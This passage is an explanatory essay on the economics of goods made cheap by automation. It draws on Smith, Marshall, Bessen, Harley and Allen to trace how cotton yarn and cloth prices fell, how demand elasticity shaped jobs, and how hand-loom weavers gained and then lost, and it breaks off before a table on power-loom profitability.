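# Abundance after automation: how cloth, salt and other scarce goods became cheap, and where the value went

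## What does it mean for a good to become cheap, and for value to move?

Cloth, salt, nails and artificial light used to be expensive. People made them slowly by hand, and most households got by with little of each. Over about two centuries, machines made all four so cheap that buyers in rich countries now hardly notice the cost. Economists and historians have argued ever since about whether the gains went to the workers who ran the machines, the machines' owners, shoppers, or people in related trades. Artificial intelligence (AI) has revived the question because it may make writing, drawing and calculation cheap, as spinning machines did with yarn. A popular answer is that "what is scarce tells you where the value will accrue," as the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel said in June 2026 when opening an interview with two economists about AI.

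Whether the line is true depends on what "cheap" and "value" mean. There are two common ways to measure "cheap", and people use "value" to mean at least five different things.

### Cheap in money, cheap in hours

Suppose a shirt costs $20 when an ordinary worker earns $10 an hour. Thirty years later the shirt costs $30, the worker earns $30 an hour, and prices in general have doubled. The shirt's price has risen by half. Adjusted for inflation, it has fallen by a quarter, to $15 in the old money. Measured in working time, it has fallen by half, from two hours to one.

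Both corrected figures are real prices, and they differ here because wages grew faster than prices in general. Most official statistics use the inflation-corrected kind. As Econlib's *Real, Relative, and Nominal Prices* explains, when economists say the real price of a bag of chips rose, they mean it rose by more than overall inflation. The version in hours is older. In *An Inquiry into the Nature and Causes of the Wealth of Nations* (1776), Adam Smith defined the real price of a thing as "the toil and trouble of acquiring it". The Dallas Fed's *1997 Annual Report* used the same measure for the necessities and luxuries of American life.

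Smith also saw problems with measuring value in labour. An hour of hard or skilled work is not the same as an hour of easy work, and nobody knows the wages of distant times and places very exactly. He used corn prices instead, because they were better recorded. A long series of prices in hours of work is only as reliable as its wage figures, and the results depend on whose wages are used.

### Water and diamonds

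A cheap good can still be important. Smith observed that nothing is more useful than water, yet it will buy almost nothing, while a diamond has hardly any use but will buy a great deal. He was distinguishing two meanings of "value", which he called "value in use" and "value in exchange". The Conversable Economist's *Thoughts on the Diamond-Water Paradox* (2013) follows the historian Michael White in doubting that Smith considered this a paradox, since a few chapters later he attributed the price of gems largely to their scarcity. The comparison became a standard classroom puzzle after Paul Samuelson included it in his 1948 textbook.

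William Stanley Jevons gave the textbook solution in *The Theory of Political Economy* (1871). A quart of water a day keeps a person alive, and several gallons more are useful for cooking and washing, but another gallon after that hardly matters. The value of that last gallon sets the price. To sell all of a plentiful supply, a seller must lower the price to what the least urgent use is worth, and nobody will pay more for the first quart when identical water is on sale beside it. Economists call the worth of one more unit its marginal utility, and the worth of the whole supply its total utility. Water has an enormous total utility and, in a wet country with pipes, a marginal utility close to zero.

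Alfred Marshall made the same point with salt in his 1890 textbook, *Principles of Economics*. People in England spent much more on tea than on salt, but shipwrecked men with a few pounds of each to last them a year would value the salt more. Salt was cheap in England because everyone already had so much of it.

### What buyers gain without paying for it

Consumer surplus is Marshall's name for the difference between the most a buyer would pay for a good rather than go without it and what the buyer pays. His examples of goods with a large surplus were matches, salt, a penny newspaper and a postage stamp.

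He illustrated the idea with an imaginary tea drinker. At 20 shillings a pound, the man would buy only one pound a year, so that pound is worth 20 shillings to him and he gains nothing by buying it. At 14 shillings he buys a second pound, which must be worth at least 14 to him. He now pays 28 shillings for tea worth at least 34 to him, a surplus of at least 6. The table continues the calculation down to 2 shillings a pound and adds a yearly budget of 1,000 shillings to show tea's share of his spending.

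| Price per pound (shillings) | Pounds bought a year | Spent on tea (shillings) | Share of budget | Worth to him, at least (shillings) | Consumer surplus (shillings) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 20 | 2.0% | 20 | 0 |
| 14 | 2 | 28 | 2.8% | 34 | 6 |
| 10 | 3 | 30 | 3.0% | 44 | 14 |
| 6 | 4 | 24 | 2.4% | 50 | 26 |
| 4 | 5 | 20 | 2.0% | 54 | 34 |
| 3 | 6 | 18 | 1.8% | 57 | 39 |
| 2 | 7 | 14 | 1.4% | 59 | 45 |

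From top to bottom, the price falls by 90 per cent. Tea's share of the man's spending falls from 2 per cent to 1.4 per cent, while his benefit from tea rises from nothing to 45 shillings. Someone who looked only at his spending would conclude that tea mattered less to him than before.

In the middle rows, as the price falls from 20 shillings to 10, the man spends *more* on tea, and its share of his budget rises by half before it starts to fall.

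Surplus is much harder to measure for real goods than for invented examples. Marshall admitted that any list of what people would pay is "highly conjectural" away from the prices they are used to. He thought this did little practical harm, since most questions concern small changes near the usual price. That reasoning does not apply to a good whose price has fallen by nine-tenths or more, so any figure for the total benefit to its buyers is rough.

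### Why spending rises first and falls later

The price elasticity of demand is the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by one per cent. If it is above one, demand is elastic, and a price cut raises total spending on the good. If it is below one, demand is inelastic, and a price cut lowers spending. The tea drinker's demand is elastic at high prices and inelastic at low ones. A cut from 20 shillings to 14 doubles his purchases. A cut from 3 shillings to 2 is larger in percentage terms but raises his purchases only from six pounds of tea to seven.

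Marshall believed that demand for nearly all goods is elastic at high prices, less so as the price falls, and hardly elastic at all once people have as much as they want. In the England of his day, salt was so cheap that people would have bought little more of it for the table if the price had fallen further, while in India, where it cost more relative to incomes, demand was still fairly elastic. He made an exception for things people buy for display, for which the appetite is almost unlimited. Demand also stays elastic for longer when a good has many uses, because each price cut makes another use worthwhile.

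In *AI and Jobs* (2018), the economist James Bessen modeled the point about uses. A buyer has a range of uses for cloth, from a first set of clothes, worth almost any price, to draperies, worth buying only when cloth is fairly cheap. When the price is high, most uses aren't worth it, and a small cut makes many of them worthwhile. Once nearly every use is worth the price, another cut adds few more. Bessen proved that for several common distributions of value across uses, there is a price above which demand is elastic and below which it is inelastic. He treated the list of uses as fixed in the model, but noted that a new product can lengthen it.

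Spending shares also move when people get richer. The income elasticity of demand is the percentage by which purchases rise when income rises by one per cent. For food it is below one. A family whose income doubles does not buy twice as much food, so food takes up a smaller share of its budget even if food prices stay the same.

### Terms from a bakery

An input is something a firm uses to make something else. A bakery's inputs include flour, the oven and the baker's hours. Complements are things people use together, so when one gets cheaper, demand for the other rises. Substitutes can take each other's place, so when one gets cheaper, demand for the other falls. If bread gets cheaper, for example, people buy more butter and fewer potatoes. Inputs can also be complements or substitutes for each other. Cheaper flour means more loaves and more work for bakers, but a cheap kneading machine means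 less work for people who knead.

The margin is the price of a product minus the cost of the materials bought to make it. If a loaf sells for $4 and its flour, yeast and salt cost $1.50, the margin is $2.50. The bakery pays wages and rent out of that, and the rest is profit. Suppose flour gets cheaper by 50 cents a loaf. If the price of bread stays the same, the margin rises to $3. That attracts a second bakery, which opens nearby, and the price of a loaf falls to $3.50. Economists call this entry, which means that new producers or workers join a trade and push down its prices and earnings.

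New competitors cannot quickly copy some things. Suppose the bakery pays $3,000 a month for the only shop site beside a railway station. The site's next best use is as a storeroom, which would bring in $1,000, so the owner would let it to a baker for anything above that. The other $2,000 is scarcity rent. Scarcity rent is income above what it takes to keep a worker, site or asset in its present use, and it arises because more of that resource cannot quickly be supplied. Workers can earn it too. A pastry cook who would stay for $25 an hour may get $40 as long as nobody else in town can do the work, but she loses the extra $15 once others have learned it.

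### Five things people call value

Jevons complained in his preface that economists were still unsure "how many meanings the word value has". Five meanings matter in arguments about cheap goods, and we can tell them apart by adding a history of costs to the example of the tea drinker. Suppose growing and drying a pound of leaf cost 19 shillings before machines took over the work and 1 shilling afterwards, while shipping it cost 1 shilling throughout.

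The price falls from 20 shillings to 2. The share of the man's spending that goes on tea falls from 2 per cent to 1.4. The yearly income that workers and owners get from this customer falls from 19 shillings to 7 for those who produce the leaf, and rises from 1 shilling to 7 for those who ship it, because they carry seven times as much. These numbers don't determine firms' profits, since a shipping company that takes in 7 shillings may have costs of 7 or of 3. The benefit to the buyer rises from nothing to 45 shillings, which is more than the 14 shillings the whole tea trade receives from him.

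The fifth kind, consumer surplus, differs from the rest because nobody receives it as income and no firm enters it in its books. Smith, in *Of the Component Parts of the Price of Commodities*, a chapter of the same book, divided the price of most goods into wages, profit and rent, so whatever buyers spend becomes somebody's income. An account that tracks only these payments can miss consumer surplus, even when it is the largest gain.

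### The argument in three steps

The claim that value moves to what is scarce has three steps. First, machines make a good cheap. Then its share of total spending falls. Finally, the income goes instead to scarce complements, the things people use with the cheap good and cannot quickly get more of.

Alex Imas, an economist at the University of Chicago and Google DeepMind, gives a current version of this argument in his 2026 essay *What will be scarce?* His main example is farming, which employed about 40 per cent of American workers in 1900 and employs fewer than 2 per cent now. Americans eat more than they did, if anything, but they spend a smaller share of their income on food, and the workers moved to factories and then to services. Imas expects AI to do the same to whatever it automates, with spending moving towards work that people want from a human being. He states that he is not claiming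 workers' share of total income must rise, or even hold steady.

In his version, people pay teachers and therapists with money they no longer spend on food. This also differs from the three steps, because teachers and therapists are not complements of cheap food in the way that ships are of cheap tea leaf. So the income might go to things used with the cheap good or to unrelated things that richer people want, and evidence for one route is not evidence for the other.

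Each step can fail while the others hold. The first fails if costs drop but a seller without rivals keeps the price up, or if new uses for an input arrive faster than new supply. Patel gave an example of the second case. An H100, a chip made for AI, cost more to rent in mid-2026 than three years earlier because smarter models had made an hour on it worth more. The price rose even though the world had far more computing power and better chips by then.

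The second step doesn't happen while demand stays elastic, as it did for the tea drinker down to 10 shillings. New kinds of goods can also prevent it. Phil Trammell, an economist at the research group Epoch, asked Patel to imagine a Mongolian of the distant past trying to predict a world of machines. That person might have expected people to have all the yurts, yogurt and horse-like transport they wanted, and to spend the rest of their money on singers. Instead, people found other things to buy, and singers' share stayed negligible. But the evidence from computing so far points the other way. The economist Chad Jones has found that computing's share of the economy has been falling, even though the number of transistors, the tiny switches inside chips, has grown at least a trillionfold, as Patel noted.

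The third step requires the complement to be scarce and to stay scarce. If a cheap substitute for it appears, demand will shift to the substitute. The step therefore depends on how easily one input can replace another, which economists measure as the elasticity of substitution. It depends just as much on how easily new suppliers can enter. The shippers in the tea example took in seven times as much money as before, but if anyone can build a ship, seven times as many ships will share that money and no shipowner will be richer. Likewise, a country can spend a growing share of its income on nurses because each nurse earns more or because it employs more nurses at the old wage, and only the higher pay is a scarcity rent.

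## How did cloth become cheap, and how much more of it did people use?

Cotton is a good test of the argument's first two steps because a few careful account books survive from firms that spun and wove it in the decades when the machines arrived. The economic historian Knick Harley, in *Prices and Profits in Cotton Textiles during the Industrial Revolution*, used these books to follow the prices of yarn and of one standard cloth, a plain calico for printing, 29 yards long and 28 inches wide. Each piece contained about 4.6 pounds of yarn, which would stretch for 80 miles.

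### Making cloth by hand

Woven cloth has two sets of threads. The warp runs lengthwise between two rollers on the loom, and the weft crosses it. The weaver presses a foot pedal to lift every other warp thread, sends a shuttle carrying the weft through the gap, then lifts the other threads and sends the shuttle back. The loom pulls the warp tight, so warp yarn has to be strong, while weft yarn can be soft. John Munro, another economic historian, explained in his lecture notes *The Industrial Revolution in Consumer Goods* (2012) that cotton yarn from European spinning wheels was too weak for warps. Most of the "cotton" cloth that English weavers made before the machines therefore had linen warps and cotton only in the weft.

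To make yarn, a spinner draws out the fibres, twists them together and winds the thread onto a spindle. On the old one-thread wheel she did this twice, as Edward Baines described in 1835 (*Edward Baines on the Mechanization of Spinning*, 2017). She first turned the wheel with one hand and with the other drew out a fleecy roll of carded cotton (cotton brushed between two wire brushes). This made a thick, lightly twisted cord called a roving, which she then spun again into yarn.

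Jane Humphries and Benjamin Schneider, in *Spinning the Industrial Revolution*, found from the records of workhouses, spinning schools and merchants that spinners produced far less than the pound a day writers at the time often claimed a woman could spin. A dozen cotton spinners at Marlborough in Wiltshire, most of them teenagers, averaged 1.52 pounds a week in the 1750s, and the fastest quarter managed about four pounds. This sample is tiny, but the larger ones for wool and flax mostly came to between one and three and a half pounds a week.

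At the Marlborough rate, one piece of Harley's calico would have needed three weeks of spinning. Munro puts the usual ratio at five spinners to one weaver, so weaving the piece would have taken only three or four days. Spinning was the bottleneck. Baines wrote that the wheels turned "from morning till night in thousands of cottages" but could not keep up with the weavers. Humphries and Schneider cite an estimate that more than a million British women and children were spinning by 1750, counting all fibres.

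Even without the flying shuttle, which John Kay invented in 1733, spinning took several times as much labour as weaving, so there was far more labour to save in making yarn. Historians have often blamed the shortage of yarn on Kay's shuttle, which let weavers work up to twice as fast. Munro disagrees, though he notes that the standard textbooks don't give his account. John Wyatt and Lewis Paul had a working spinning machine by 1733 and knew nothing of Kay's shuttle, which spread first among wool weavers and reached cotton much later. Munro thinks the inventors wanted better yarn at least as much as cheaper yarn. Merchants wanted an English all-cotton cloth to compete with Indian calico abroad, but the cloths they took to West Africa tended to fall apart, and buyers there refused them.

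### What each machine did

The spinning jenny, which James Hargreaves patented in 1770, was in effect a spinning wheel with many spindles, eight at first and later as many as 100. One large wheel turned them all. The spinner drew a carriage holding the rovings away from the turning spindles, which stretched and twisted every thread at once, and then pushed the carriage back to wind the yarn onto them. The jenny was cheap, hand-powered and small enough to fit in a cottage, but its yarn was soft and good only for weft.

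Richard Arkwright's water frame, patented in 1769, spun warp thread. Cotton passed between pairs of rollers, each pair turning faster than the one before, which drew the fibres out as spinners had done with their fingers. A spindle then twisted the thread hard. Wyatt and Paul had already used rollers, but their mills failed and they went bankrupt. Arkwright's yarn was coarse but strong, so English weavers could at last make sound cloth entirely of cotton. In 1771 he set up a water-powered mill at Cromford in Derbyshire, which became a model for later factories.

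Samuel Crompton's mule of 1779 drew out the cotton with rollers, then stretched it further with a moving carriage while the spindles twisted it. The yarn was both strong and fine, so the same machine could make warps and wefts, and the best of it matched the yarn in Indian muslin. Mules with 300 spindles were common by 1800, and the "self-acting" mule that Richard Roberts introduced in 1825 had as many as 1,600.

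Munro gives these figures for the labour in 100 pounds of cotton yarn:

| Method | Hours of work per 100 pounds |
|---|---|
| Indian hand spinning, 18th century | over 50,000 |
| Crompton's first mule, 1779 | 2,000 |
| 100-spindle mule, 1790s | 1,000 |
| Water-powered mule, 1800 | 300 |
| Roberts's self-acting mule, 1825 | 135 |
| Machines of 1972 | 40 |

The drop from 50,000 hours to 2,000 overstates how much labour Crompton's first machine saved in England. The Indian spinners used a hanging spindle, which makes excellent yarn but is very slow, instead of a wheel. If the Marlborough spinners worked 60 hours a week, they would have needed about 4,000 hours for 100 pounds, though their yarn was probably much coarser. The later improvements are easier to compare because they were all made to the same kind of machine. Between 1779 and 1825 the hours fell by a factor of 15, so much of the saving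 came from making Crompton's mule bigger and faster after he invented it. *Reassessing Productivity and Technological Change in British Cotton Spinning*, a conference paper based on the accounts of 14 firms, supports this by dating the fastest growth in output per worker to mule spinning between 1790 and 1815.

Weaving changed much later. In 1785 Edmund Cartwright patented a power loom that used water power to lift the warp threads and throw the shuttle. It moved in jerks, which broke the warp or spoiled the cloth, and the factory he opened in 1787 failed. Other inventors spent decades improving it, and power looms began to spread in Britain only in the 1820s. Roberts was making more than 4,000 a year by 1825. Munro also attributes the delay to the supply of hand weavers, who were easy to find and whose number rose from 75,000 in the 1790s to over 250,000 in the 1830s. Manufacturers could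 also stop giving them work in a slump, whereas expensive power looms would stand idle.

Raw cotton got cheaper too. In 1792 Eli Whitney invented the cotton gin, a machine that separates the short fibres of American cotton from the seeds. Munro reports that the price of cotton from the American South then fell by 75 per cent, and that exports grew from half a million lb in 1793 to 120 million lb in 1820. Enslaved people grew and picked this cotton, and the gin made slavery much more profitable for their owners.

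### The price of yarn

Spinners measure the fineness of yarn by its count, the number of 840-yard hanks that weigh one pound. A higher count means thinner thread and more spinning in every pound. A pound of 18-count yarn is about 9 miles long, 40-count 19 miles, and 100-count 48 miles.

The next table gives Harley's prices for three counts. He adjusted them for inflation with a cost-of-living index, and they are roughly in early-1820s money.

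| Period | 18-count weft (pence per pound) | 40-count (pence per pound) | 100-count (pence per pound) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1780/4 | 47 | 168 | no figure |
| 1785/9 | 47 | 142 | 761 |
| 1790/4 | 36 | 97 | 318 |
| 1795/9 | 36 | 77 | 112 |
| 1805/9 | 19 | 39 | 66 |
| 1815/9 | 15 | 30 | 62 |
| 1825/7 | 10 | 20 | 52 |

Over the whole period the price of coarse yarn fell by 79 per cent, that of 40-count yarn by 88 per cent and that of 100-count yarn by 93 per cent. Most of the fall in the price of the finest yarn came within ten years, from 761 pence in the late 1780s to 112 in the late 1790s. Coarse weft fell only from 47 pence to 36 over the same decade.

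The main reason is that spinning machines could not reduce the cost of growing cotton. In the late 1780s raw cotton cost about 19 pence a pound in the money of the time. A pound of coarse yarn sold for 33 pence, so cotton made up more than half the price, and even free spinning would not have halved it. A pound of fine, 100-count yarn sold for 532 pence. Fine yarn needed better cotton than the average, but even cotton at three times the usual price would have made up only a ninth of the total. Nearly all the rest paid for preparing and spinning the fibre, the work that machines took over. The mule was also especially good at spinning high-count yarn, which wheels and early jennies could hardly spin at all.

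Competition turned lower costs into lower prices. Arkwright and his partners made large profits while his patents held, but rivals were copying the machines before he lost the patents in the 1780s. Once anyone could build a water frame, new mills opened and the price of yarn fell quickly.

### Why cloth fell later

The price of Harley's standard calico fell from 49.0 shillings a piece in 1782/85 to 9.8 in 1826/30, a drop of 80 per cent in real terms. Because mills often sold yarn to separate weaving firms, Harley could divide the price into the cost of raw cotton, a spinning margin and a weaving margin. The spinning margin is the price of the yarn in a piece minus the cost of the raw cotton, and the weaving margin is the price of the cloth minus the cost of the yarn. All figures in the table are in shillings, and some rows don't add up exactly because of rounding.

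| Period | Raw cotton | Spinning margin | Weaving margin | Price of the cloth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1782/85 | 11.4 | 31.5 | 6.1 | 49.0 |
| 1791/95 | 10.6 | 15.1 | 9.0 | 34.6 |
| 1796/1800 | 11.8 | 8.2 | 10.9 | 30.9 |
| 1806/10 | 7.3 | 3.5 | 5.0 | 15.8 |
| 1811/15 | 6.7 | 2.7 | 10.1 | 19.5 |
| 1816/20 | 5.9 | 2.9 | 7.9 | 16.7 |
| 1826/30 | 2.8 | 2.5 | 4.5 | 9.8 |

The cloth became 39.2 shillings cheaper. A smaller spinning margin accounts for 29.0 shillings of that (about three-quarters), cheaper cotton for 8.6, and weaving for only 1.6.

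By the late 1790s the price of the yarn in a piece of cloth had fallen by more than half, but the price of the cloth had fallen by only 37 per cent. Manufacturers kept their existing looms because no better loom worked well enough to be worth having until the 1820s. Meanwhile, cheap yarn had raised the demand for weaving, and the weaving margin rose from 6.1 shillings to 10.9, which increased weavers' earnings for a time. The margin fell after 1800 as more people took up the trade and war cut off exports, then jumped again when European markets reopened after 1812. Power looms began to push it down only in the 1820s.

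The real price of cloth had fallen by about two-thirds by 1806/10, before power looms had spread. Spinning had become so cheap that cloth became cheap too, even though people still wove it by hand.

### How far did prices fall?

Javier Cuenca Esteban had earlier estimated the price of cotton cloth from partial information and a number of assumptions. He calculated that, before adjusting for inflation, it fell by nearly a third between 1770 and 1801 and by nearly half between 1801 and 1815, while the cost of living almost doubled. In real terms, cloth would then have cost only about a sixth as much in 1815 as in 1770. Harley (1998), in *Cotton Textile Prices and the Industrial Revolution*, replied that the accounts of actual firms show a large but much smaller fall. In his table, cloth in 1811/15 still cost two-fifths of what it had in 1782/85.

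The two comparisons start at different dates, but that probably explains little of the gap, because coarse yarn cost 33 pence a pound in both 1769 and the early 1780s. Cuenca Esteban replied in *Factory costs, market prices, and Indian calicos* (1999), where he pointed to the difference between factory costs and full market prices for the years 1779 to 1798. If Harley's early figures leave out part of what buyers paid, the true starting price was higher and the fall was steeper. The answer matters to historians of British growth, who use such prices to work out from the country's earnings how much cloth it made.

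Harley's evidence also has gaps. He had the accounts of only three firms, and his calico prices come from a Manchester printer who published them in 1861. Harley acknowledges that this calico was made with finer yarn than most weavers used in the 1780s. Since the price of fine yarn fell furthest, the price of an ordinary cloth of that decade probably fell by less than 80 per cent. The yarn prices are more reliable than the cloth prices, and both historians agree that yarn became much cheaper.

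### How much more did people buy?

Much of the new British output went abroad. In Munro's table, exports of cotton goods rose from £4.2 million a year in 1796–1800 to £17.2 million in 1826–30, when they made up nearly half of all British-made exports. The real price of Harley's calico fell by two-thirds in the same years, so the quantity exported must have grown far more than fourfold. Foreign customers spent more on cotton as it got cheaper, as the tea drinker did when prices were high. But British merchants were also reaching new markets and displacing Indian weavers, so the export figures cannot isolate the effect of price.

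American records give a clearer view because they cover one country's buyers for nearly two centuries. In *Automation and Jobs* (2017), the longer paper behind *AI and Jobs*, James Bessen counted the yards of cotton cloth that Americans made, added net imports, divided by population, and compared the result with output per hour in the mills. In the nineteenth century, output per hour rose nearly 30-fold and consumption of cotton cloth rose 100-fold. A hundred times as much cloth at a thirtieth of the labour per yard takes more than three times as many hours, so the industry needed more workers even though machines had removed most of the work from each yard.

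### When productivity creates jobs

Bessen explained this with a short piece of algebra. Let L be the number of workers and A the number of yards each one makes, so that output is A × L. Competition keeps the price p equal to the labour cost of a yard, which is the wage w divided by A. At that price people buy D(p) yards. Output must equal purchases, so

L = D(p) / A

Taking logarithms, which turn percentage changes into simple differences, gives

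ln L = ln D(p) − ln A

Now let A rise by one per cent while the wage stays the same. The price falls by one per cent, and purchases rise by ε per cent, where ε is the price elasticity of demand. But each yard needs one per cent less labour. Therefore

change in ln L ÷ change in ln A = ε − 1

If the elasticity is above one, employment grows when workers become more productive. If it is below one, employment shrinks.

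For American cotton, Bessen estimated an elasticity of demand of 2.13 in 1810 and 0.02 in 1995. Suppose an industry has 1,000 workers who each weave 100 yards a day, and a better machine raises that to 110. The price falls by about 9 per cent. With the 1810 elasticity, buyers take 122,500 yards a day instead of 100,000, and the industry needs 1,114 workers. With the 1995 elasticity, they take only about 100,200 yards, and it needs 911. The formula gives an employment gain of 11.3 per cent in the first case and a loss of 9.8 per cent in the second, which differ slightly from these results because it is exact only for very small changes.

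Bessen made the same estimates for steel and for cars:

| Industry | Elasticity at the start | Elasticity at the end | Growth in output per hour, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton | 2.13 (1810) | 0.02 (1995) | 2.9% |
| Steel | 3.49 (1860) | 0.16 (1982) | 2.4% |
| Cars | 6.77 (1910) | 0.15 (2007) | 1.4% |

In textiles, steel and car making, employment rose for decades and then fell, even though productivity grew throughout. American mills weaving cotton and synthetic cloth had over 300,000 production workers in 1958 and 16,000 in 2011. The main steel industry went from over 500,000 workers to 100,000. Employment in car making peaked almost a century after employment in textiles.

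In Bessen's account, whether jobs grow or shrink as productivity rises depends on the price elasticity of demand, and faster progress only speeds up the change. Productivity grew faster in cotton than in cars over these periods. It also grew faster in nineteenth-century cotton mills than on grain farms, yet the mills took on workers while farming's share of employment fell.

### Why demand ran out

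Bessen argues that the elasticity of demand fell because buyers already had cloth for their most valuable uses, and the remaining uses were worth less to them. An older explanation is that cloth, like food, is a necessity, so people spend a smaller share of their budgets on it as they get richer. Bessen accepts that this may help explain the decline in jobs, but it does not explain why purchases of cloth soared in the nineteenth century, when it was also a necessity. He also thinks prices changed too much to ignore. Between 1810 and 2011, American income per person rose 30-fold, while output per hour in cotton textiles rose more than 800-fold.

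He adds that inflation-adjusted prices fell about a thousandfold, which does not fit his model. If the price of a yard equals the wage divided by output per hour, then its price *in hours of work* fell about 800-fold. Wages rose much faster than prices in general, so the inflation-adjusted fall would be much smaller, roughly 27-fold if wages kept pace with income per person. His estimates depend on the price in hours because he assumes people weigh the cost of cloth against their own time.

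### What the model leaves out

Employment depends on the number of customers as well as on how much each one buys, so Bessen multiplies demand per person by population to predict jobs. The US population grew from 5.3 million in 1800 to 76 million in 1900. If the 100-fold rise in consumption is a national total, as his wording suggests, the average American used only about seven times as much cloth in 1900 as in 1800, while productivity rose 30-fold. In that case, without population growth, the industry would have needed fewer hours of work in 1900 than in 1800. Demand per person must also have become inelastic well before the century ended, so elastic demand explains the early growth in jobs better than the later growth.

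The model also assumes that no close substitute is getting cheaper at the same time. Bessen argues that this is roughly true of early cotton. Households made most wool and linen for themselves, and in Philadelphia in 1820 wool cost 75 cents a pound against 15 cents for cotton sheeting. Synthetic fibres are a more serious problem, so he adds synthetic cloth to the total from 1930. His later figures therefore describe demand for cotton and synthetics combined.

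Bessen also simplifies by treating labour as the only cost in the price, whereas raw cotton made up 29 per cent of the price of calico in Harley's data for 1826/30. Bessen's argument requires only that price relative to wages move in proportion to labour per yard, and in his American data the two have a correlation of 0.98. If materials stayed expensive while labour became more productive, price would fall by less, and demand would have to be more elastic for employment to keep growing.

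Trade is the largest omission for recent decades. Bessen ended his estimates of textile demand at 1995 because Americans were buying more and more clothes from abroad, and his figures leave out the cloth in those imports. To separate the causes of job losses, he compared the actual number of textile workers with the number his model predicts from productivity and demand. The industry lost 334,000 production jobs between 1950 and 2011, and the model accounts for 238,000 of them, or 71 per cent. After 1995 it accounts for only 36,000 of the 104,000 jobs lost. He attributes most of the rest to the collapse of American clothing factories, which had been the mills' customers. Imports of cloth itself were only about 9 per cent of domestic production in 2005. The fall to 16,000 workers therefore reflects foreign competition as well as saturated demand.

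Finally, the American figures begin too late to include the people whom the first machines replaced. By 1810, British spinning jennies, frames and mules had been in use for decades. Bessen's formula describes workers who stay in a trade and become more productive, but most of the women and children who spun by hand at home did not become mill workers.

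## Who gained and who lost when cloth became cheap?

In Harley's figures, the price of the yarn in a piece of calico fell by 22.9 shillings between the early 1780s and the late 1790s, but the price of the cloth fell by only 18.1. The other 4.8 shillings went to the people who turned yarn into cloth, whose margin rose from 6.1 shillings a piece to 10.9. They kept about a fifth of the saving on yarn, and buyers of cloth got the rest.

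That split did not last. The table follows it from the starting point of 1782/85, in shillings per piece and in early-1820s money.

| Period | Fall in cost of yarn | Change in weaving margin | Fall in price of cloth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1796/1800 | 22.9 | +4.8 | 18.1 |
| 1806/10 | 32.1 | −1.1 | 33.2 |
| 1811/15 | 33.5 | +4.0 | 29.5 |
| 1826/30 | 37.7 | −1.6 | 39.2 |

By 1806–10, buyers had received the whole saving on yarn and a little more. The weaving margin rose by about an eighth of that saving during the boom of 1811–15, then fell again. By the late 1820s it was 4.5 shillings, a quarter below its level before the boom.

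The buyers in this calculation bought plain, unprinted cloth, and most were calico printers or merchants. Harley's prices cover only these sales, so they don't show how much of the saving reached the families who wore the cloth.

### The hand-loom weavers' golden age

Most weavers worked in their own cottages. A manufacturer supplied the yarn, with the warp already wound on a roller, and paid for the finished cloth by the piece. The weaving margin had to cover his costs and profit as well as the weaver's pay. The economic historian Robert Allen (2016), in *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom*, used this to work out what weavers earned:

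weekly income = (price of cloth − cost of yarn − manufacturer's costs and income) × pieces woven per week

Allen assumed that a good male weaver spent 47.5 hours a week at the loom and took Monday off as well as Sunday. At full speed he made 100 picks (passes of the shuttle) a minute, but he spent about a third of his time setting up the loom and mending broken threads, so he averaged 65. At that rate he would have woven about two pieces of Harley's calico a week. If all of the extra 4.8 shillings per piece had gone to him, he would have earned about ten shillings more a week.

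William Radcliffe, whose family wove cotton, remembered even larger gains. He wrote in his 1828 memoirs, which Harley quotes, that a father in 1770 earned 8 to 10.5 shillings a week at his loom. Radcliffe called the years from 1788 to 1803 "the golden age of this great trade", when families brought home 40 to 120 shillings a week. He was writing 25 years later and counting everyone in the household who wove, so his figures are a poor guide to one man's wage.

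Allen's comparison of weavers with building labourers is more useful. In 1768 a Manchester weaver and a building labourer earned about the same. From the late 1790s, the weaver earned more for about 20 years. The extra pay was a scarcity rent, since weavers would presumably have kept weaving for a labourer's wage.

Allen writes that weavers earned double or triple what a labourer did, but his own calculation gives a smaller average gap. He estimates that if weavers had earned only a labourer's wage in 1800–14, a piece of calico would have sold for 249 pence instead of 279. A weaver making two pieces a week therefore earned a little over five shillings more than a labourer. That would double a labourer's wage only if the labourer earned about five shillings a week, at a time when women in the weaving mills were getting about eleven. Weavers must have earned double or triple a labourer's wage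 only in the best years.

High earnings attracted more weavers. Harley describes many workers moving into weaving from older trades after the machines made yarn cheap, and Allen estimates that there were close to a quarter of a million weavers by 1810–20. This entry lowered earnings, as it did for the bakery. Napoleon's ban on British goods and Britain's own blockade then cut off much of the export trade, just when the industry had more weavers than ever.

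Harley and Allen disagree about when weavers did well. In Harley's figures, the margin was highest in 1796/1800 and weavers' real earnings began to fall soon afterwards, recovering briefly when European markets reopened after 1812. Allen finds that weavers of printing calico earned no more than labourers in the late 1780s and early 1790s, then did well until after the Battle of Waterloo in 1815, apart from a brief drop when war resumed in 1803. The two accounts are hardest to reconcile for 1806–10, in the middle of Allen's golden age, when the margin was 5.0 shillings, lower than before the boom began.

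Those years also help separate the effect of new weavers entering the trade from that of the power loom. Only a few firms had power looms by 1810, so extra weavers and lost markets were enough to halve the margin. After the wars, in 1821/25, the margin was 6.8 shillings, within the range of 6 to 7 that Harley considers normal. It fell well below that range only when power looms spread.

Hand-loom weavers' wages collapsed in the 1820s, and their jobs disappeared soon after. Allen calculates that by mid-century a building labourer in Lancashire earned three to four times as much as a weaver.

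### Why a slow power loom was worth building

Edmund Cartwright got the idea for his power loom in 1784, at a dinner with gentlemen from Manchester. He reasoned that if French clockwork figures could play a dulcimer, a machine should be able to weave calico. He spent about £30,000 on the loom and never made a profit from it. William Horrocks of Stockport began work on a loom in 1795, had about 50 running by 1800, and in 1803 patented a version that used a crank to drive the moving parts.

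Horrocks's power loom was the first that mills could use commercially. It made only 35 effective picks a minute, compared with a hand weaver's 65, but a mill could run it for 12 to 14 hours a day, and the women who tended it earned less than hand weavers. Weavers also had to stiffen the warp with flour paste, which took up a good deal of their time. In 1803 Thomas Johnson patented a dressing machine that did this before the warp went onto the loom, so one woman with an assistant could run two power looms instead of one.

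Allen argues that the loom would still have lost money if hand weavers had been cheap. Power-loom cloth had to sell at the same price as handmade cloth, and that price was high partly because hand weavers earned so much. He tested this with a model of a mill with 100 looms, which cost about £4,500 to build. The yearly return r on the investment is the one that satisfies

K = Σ (pq − c) ÷ (1 + r)^t, added up over years t = 1 to 10

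K is the cost of the mill, p the price of a piece of cloth, q the number of pieces made in a year, and c the yearly running costs. A faster loom raises q, but the wages of the women who mind it stay the same. Mill owners expected to earn 10 to 15 per cent a year. The table gives the loom speed at which Allen's mill would have earned enough to be worth building.

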